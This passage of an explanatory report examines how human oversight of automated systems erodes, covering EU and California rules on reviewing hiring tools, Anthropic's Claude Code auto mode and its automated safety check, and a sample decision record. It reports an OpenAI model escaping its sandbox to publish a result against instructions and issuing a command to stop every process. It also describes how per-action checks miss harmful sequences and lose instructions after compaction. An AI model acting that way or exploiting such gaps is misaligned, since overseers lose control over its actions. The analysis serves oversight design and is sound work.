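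The original supplier may not have to help. An amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the supplier to give the new provider documentation and information about known failures. But the supplier is exempt if it clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The hotel chain could then have to document a model it didn't build.

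Article 25 is much less useful when the only change is that a reviewer pays less attention. The hotel chain bought its screening tool to recommend rejections, and the tool still does that in September. The recruiter now reviews the recommendations less carefully, but the tool's purpose is the same.

Article 14 addresses the recruiter's problem more directly. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider could meet much of its duty with a clear warning and an "overturn" button, but the recruiter could have had both and still confirmed a rejection every four seconds.

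### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

Like the logging duties, these AI Act duties do not apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law often called the AI Omnibus, set that date.

If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally applies to its operators only after a significant change in its design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private hotel chain could therefore keep a screening tool from 2026, let its recruiters stop reading applications in 2028, and remain outside the high-risk rules because nobody had redesigned the software.

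The AI Omnibus did not amend Article 22 of the GDPR, and it expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from specific provisions on matters such as bias detection. But the Omnibus is part of a broader package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Another proposal in that package would reword Article 22, so a company that relies on the current wording also needs to monitor that proposal.

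### Who would notice, and what would prove it

The hotel chain is responsible for noticing that its recruiter has stopped reading. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law's data protection principles, and the prohibition in Article 22 applies even if nobody complains. However, the chain's records show a named employee confirming every rejection. In *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, the law firm Kennedys advises companies to document their human review protocols. This is sensible, but a protocol written in January would not show that the recruiter had stopped reading by September.

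Outsiders have a harder time telling how a decision was made. A credit agency doesn't normally see how each lender reaches its decisions, and a rejected job applicant gets an email with a recruiter's name at the bottom. OQ at least knew that a score existed, but she still waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling, from her complaint to the commissioner in October 2018 until December 2023.

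Like the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, the 98 per cent figure would not prove the case by itself. Perhaps the hotels need chefs and most of the rejected applicants have never worked in a kitchen. The four-second reviews are better evidence, if the company logged their length, but they don't show whether the tool changed any outcomes.

The chain could find that out with a blind sample, by mixing 100 applications the tool had rejected with others, removing the tool's labels and asking the recruiter to assess them all properly. If she rejected 97 of the 100, the tool's rejections would mostly match her own judgment. If she rejected only 75, as her January record suggests, the label would account for about 23 rejections in every 100, or 230 people a month. The sample wouldn't show whether those 230 should have been rejected, since the tool may assess chefs more accurately than she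 does.

Courts can examine whether a human review was more than nominal. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, finding that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. The UK and California tests took effect only in 2026, so courts have had little time to rule on how much attention human reviewers must give. UK ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. No authority can yet enforce the AI Act's oversight duties for hiring tools.

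### Whether the tests reward token review

If a company can avoid legal duties by involving a person, it has a reason to involve that person as little as possible. California's current rules are more open to this objection than an earlier draft was. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* would also have covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision. That draft would have covered the hotel chain even in January, if the recruiter gave the tool's recommendation heavy weight. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism, according to Faegre Drinker, and coverage now depends on what the reviewer does.

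Token review usually isn't considered enough to satisfy the legal tests. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, states that review must be timely, meaningful, competent and "more than a token gesture". In California, the reviewer needs training, explicit authority and time to read, so the National Law Review expects relatively senior people to do the work.

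This answers the objection on paper, but some of the requirements are easier for a company to prove than others. A training certificate shows competence and a job description shows authority, but both stay accurate even if the reviewer stops reading. Training also does little to prevent complacency. Senior staff may have the authority to overrule a tool but less time for each application, so choosing reviewers for their authority could further reduce attention, which is the first thing lost to boundary creep.

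The SCHUFA approach gives companies less reason to hire a token reviewer, because a score can still count as a decision when the bank clerk who reviews it nearly always follows it. But a bank might also appear to draw strongly on an accurate score if its officers read every file and almost always agree with the score. If careful and careless review have the same legal result, the bank has one less reason to pay for careful review.

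## What a formal decision to widen autonomy looks like

A company that finds careful review too burdensome can openly decide to give it up instead of letting it lapse. Anthropic did this for Claude Code in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In auto mode, Claude can freely read files and edit code in the project folder, and a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews nearly everything else before it runs. Claude Code prompts the user mainly when the user's own rules require it or when the second model keeps blocking Claude's actions.

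### From an option to a default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as a preview for the Team plan. Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan in May. In June, it let customers of three cloud providers opt in, and in July it made the mode available to all users. The default changed on 14 August for the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

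Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that auto mode would at first stay optional for Enterprise customers, to give administrators time to evaluate it. In late September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a page of the product's documentation, still listed manual approval as the Enterprise default. A later version of the page lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Anthropic probably made the change in late September or early October.

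Enterprise administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode. In the Claude apps, Enterprise accounts kept their existing default when the others switched in October, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing it.

### What Anthropic put on record

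Anthropic's announcement of 7 August has most of the parts of a formal decision. It names the change and the date, presents evidence, explains how to keep the old setting, and states the limit that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. On 14 August, Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that the new default had taken effect.

Anthropic also publishes long lists of what the check allows and blocks by default, though customers can change the rules. For example, it lets the agent install software the project already declares and delete jobs the agent created in the same session. It blocks changes to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, and merging a pull request no human has approved. The kitchen shop never wrote such a list for its "routine" tickets.

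Conner Phillippi, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote the announcement with named contributors, but it doesn't identify who made the decision. It also gives no date for reconsidering the default and no result that would lead Anthropic to reverse it. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers but hasn't published the conditions under which it would.

The October extension has weaker support. Anthropic notes that the data in its announcement is only for Claude Code, and the update gives no separate figures for the apps. A developer can usually compare a bad edit with the previous version and undo it, but someone using an app to handle email may not be able to do that. Anthropic says it used its findings to improve auto mode in all its products, but good results in one kind of work are limited evidence about another, as Summer Yue found with her inbox.

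Some of the evidence for Claude Code also reveals little about how well the check works. In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which has no check. The models themselves resisted almost every attack, so there was almost nothing left for the check to stop.

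### The comparison among flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from real work is its comparison of flagged sessions from May and June. In those sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval (6.3 per cent) than in auto mode (2.4 per cent).

A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 0 meant something easily undone, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 7 or more counted as "serious". Manual sessions did worse at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

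Anthropic doesn't report what share of each group its systems flagged, and a difference between those shares could reverse the result. Suppose the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would then involve serious harm. Auto mode loses its advantage if the systems flag its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Nothing published suggests that they do, but auto mode lets Claude work for longer without stopping, so a session may contain more actions that could set off a flag.

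Auto mode was also still optional in May and June, and at launch Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, which usually have no live database to damage. If other users switch out of auto mode for production work, as Chad Kunsman of Gusto does, manual sessions will include more of the work that could do serious harm, and auto mode would look safer even if its check caught nothing.

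Anthropic doesn't name the model that graded the sessions or report how often people agreed with its scores. The check runs on a Claude model by default. If the grader was also a Claude model, the check and the grader may miss the same kinds of harm. Any harm they both missed would go uncounted, making auto mode look better than it is.

The announcement doesn't give the number of flagged sessions either, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The comparison is consistent with the view that auto mode is safer for most users, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to justify the new default. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence because the testers and the check were given the same commands.

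### What gets past each kind of reviewer

Suppose a team's agents take 1,000 actions a week that need review, and five are harmful. The table uses the testers' catch rate, the automated check's catch rate on the same commands, and an assumed rate of 60 per cent for attentive reviewers. The assumed rate is close to what people achieved in Yan's experiment with everyday tasks.

| Reviewer | Share of harmful actions caught | Harmful actions that pass in a week | Harmful actions that pass in a year |
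|---|---|---|---|
| People clicking through prompts | 13.6 per cent | 4.32 | 225 |
| Attentive people | 60 per cent | 2.00 | 104 |
| Automated check | 89 per cent | 0.55 | 29 |

The check will also block some of the 995 harmless actions. If it wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, there will be about ten mistaken blocks a week and 4.45 correct ones, so roughly two blocks in three are mistakes. At five minutes each, handling the mistakes takes the team 50 minutes a week. Attentive reviewers who spend 15 seconds on each of the 1,000 actions need just over four hours, even if they never refuse a harmless one. Mistaken blocks would take as much time only if the check wrongly blocked about 5 per cent of harmless actions.

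Those error rates and times are invented. At Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May included a block, according to Vorwerck, but the company hasn't said how many of the blocks were correct. Claude can often find another way to do the task after a block, so five minutes may be too high.

A check with a high average catch rate can also miss one kind of harm entirely. If nine kinds of harm are equally common, a check that always catches eight of them and never catches the ninth has a catch rate of 89 per cent. If a team's five harmful actions each week are all of the ninth kind, the check lets all five through, and the team would have been better off with the people who clicked through prompts.

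People share blind spots too, such as commands that few of them understand. But one developer may notice what another misses, whereas Claude Code's customers all rely on much the same check. If attentive people and the check made unrelated mistakes, using both would let through 0.22 harmful actions a week (5 × 0.4 × 0.11), or about one a month. If the people missed everything the check missed, they would add nothing, and 0.55 a week would still get through. Adding another check built on the same model would probably be closer to the second case.

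One advantage of a shared check is that a single repair protects everyone. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing Claude Code's check with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Anthropic says these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7 per cent is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

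### Does auto mode prevent creep or ratify it?

Auto mode prevents some boundary creep. It suspends very broad allow-rules, such as the one that permits any Python program, and sends those commands to the check instead. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user changes mode. A quarter of interactive sessions used to start in bypass mode, which had no check, so auto mode adds one for those users. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

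Anthropic's own reasoning supports calling the change a ratification of existing habits. The company concluded from the 97 per cent approval rate that many users were approving prompts by reflex, and it made skipping that review the default. Users who had been reading the prompts lost that oversight if they accepted the new default.

Anthropic has added the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to some approval prompts, so a developer approving one command can turn off most later prompts with the same click. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

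Since August, Anthropic has changed many smaller boundaries and announced the changes in its public release notes. On 9 November, for example, it stopped asking users of auto mode before turning on "mods" (small add-ons to Claude Code) that Claude writes. The mods' actions also stopped triggering approval prompts, even where a user's rules require one, though rules that forbid an action still apply. Other releases added prompts, including one before a code-checking command that Claude Code used to run without asking. A company that reviewed auto mode in August would have to read the release notes regularly to know what its approval now covers.

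Auto mode probably reduces the tool's autonomy for people who used bypass mode and increases it for people who read every prompt. Anthropic's figures suggest that few people read every prompt. Openly approving a habit is still better than leaving it unrecorded, because customers can then dispute the evidence and choose another setting.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI decided to restrict autonomy instead. On 20 July 2026, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* disclosed that the company had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the model had worked around restrictions in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't revealed. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish a result, although it had been told to post results only to Slack.

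OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI explains that each step in a run can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Claude Code's check receives the user's messages and most of the agent's earlier actions, but it evaluates one action at a time, so it may be more likely to miss such a sequence.

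To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access under monitoring, and after several weeks had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

This account is less complete than Anthropic's. OpenAI doesn't give a catch rate or the dates of the pause, or say who ordered it. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to stop every process the model could reach, which had no effect only because it timed out. The rating seems to be based more on the outcome than on the potential damage.

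OpenAI could reverse its decision because few people had access and somebody was watching. It handled a separate pause in August similarly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume.

### A one-page decision record

A useful decision record can fit on one page, with six entries. Anthropic's documentation shows how to list permitted actions and excluded cases, and its announcement shows how to present evidence. OpenAI's pause is a reason to choose a trigger for withdrawal in advance, since a company has little time to debate one during an incident. The record also needs an owner and an expiry date, which neither company published. The kitchen shop's auto-send had no owner or expiry date, so it stayed on after the holidays.

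Suppose the shop starts again after the auditor's visit. It turns off auto-send and automatic refunds, has people read every reply for six weeks, and then fills in this record:

| Entry | Support-reply tool |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | From 1 March 2027, the tool may answer questions about delivery dates with no person reading the reply first. It uses its own account, which can look up orders and send email but can't issue refunds. |
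| Excluded cases | Restaurant customers, complaints, refunds and any reply that states a company rule. The software saves these replies as drafts. |
| Evidence | Two people read 1,200 delivery replies between 18 January and 26 February. Two replies gave the wrong date. The readers also caught 18 of 20 planted errors. |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of support. Shift supervisors may turn auto-send off, but only she may turn it back on. |
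| Expiry date | 31 May 2027. The software then returns to drafts unless she renews the decision. |
| Trigger for withdrawal | Three wrong replies in a week, a day with twice the usual number of delivery questions, or a new model or function from the vendor. |

With two errors in 1,200 replies, the true error rate is probably below about 0.5 per cent. The shop gets about 40 delivery questions a day, so it should expect no more than about one wrong date a week. Three in a week would be a warning that something has changed. But once nobody reads the replies, the shop will learn of a mistake only if a customer complains, so somebody has to keep reading a sample, perhaps 40 sent replies a week.

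Software needs to enforce the exclusions. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's check applies an instruction such as "don't push" only while the instruction remains in the conversation, and that compaction can remove it. Yue believes her agent lost an instruction this way. Anthropic recommends a rule that blocks the action instead. It is also safer to exclude everything the record doesn't permit. By default, the check treats only the project folder and the code repositories already connected to it as trusted, and customers have to add anything else.

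With this record, the engineer couldn't have connected the payment system in September without a new decision, because the tool's account can't issue refunds. The record wouldn't have shown that representatives had stopped reading drafts in April, since it covers only replies that go out unread. For the drafts that people still review, the shop would need another trigger, such as a rise in the number of drafts approved too quickly for anyone to have read them.

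A company that uses Claude Code could fill in the same page for auto mode. Some of the evidence should come from the company's own use. This was harder to collect until 15 October, two months after the default changed, when Anthropic added a field to the usage data that separates the check's decisions from those of ordinary permission rules.

### Whether records push use out of sight

The main objection to such records is that they slow people down, and people who find the process tiresome will avoid it. Hidden use is worse than open use without a record, because nobody can monitor it. The experience of Anthropic's customers gives this objection some support. According to Anthropic, permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely. Engineers at Nuro hated the prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. Vorwerck presents Kai Zhou's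 home-made approval tool as a response to that tension.

Delaying the decision can reduce output even if everyone obeys the rules. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. Keen developers may have adopted the mode first, so the mode may not have caused the whole difference. If it did, a team that normally completes 40 pull requests a month would miss out on about ten extra by waiting a month for formal approval.

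But the record takes perhaps an hour to write. Most of the shop's delay comes from six weeks of reading, and a company can accept less evidence if it sets an earlier expiry date. The supervisor in June needed an answer that afternoon. The shop could let any supervisor turn on auto-send with a three-line record and have the software turn it off after two weeks. That would have cleared the queue and ended around the time the two people came back from holiday.

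A company with 60 tools and quarterly renewals would have 240 decisions a year, about one every working day, and whoever signed them would soon stop reading them, as happens with approval prompts. The company could require the full page only for changes that let a tool send messages, spend money, delete data or gain access, and renew the harmless ones once a year.

No published study appears to have measured whether decision records reduce or increase hidden use. The examples from Gusto and Nuro suggest that people work around the approved process when it is too slow, so a record that permits something practical may meet less resistance than a ban. A company could also give staff a month to report, without penalty, the tools and settings they already use, because the supervisor who turned on auto-send in June would otherwise have a good reason not to mention it.
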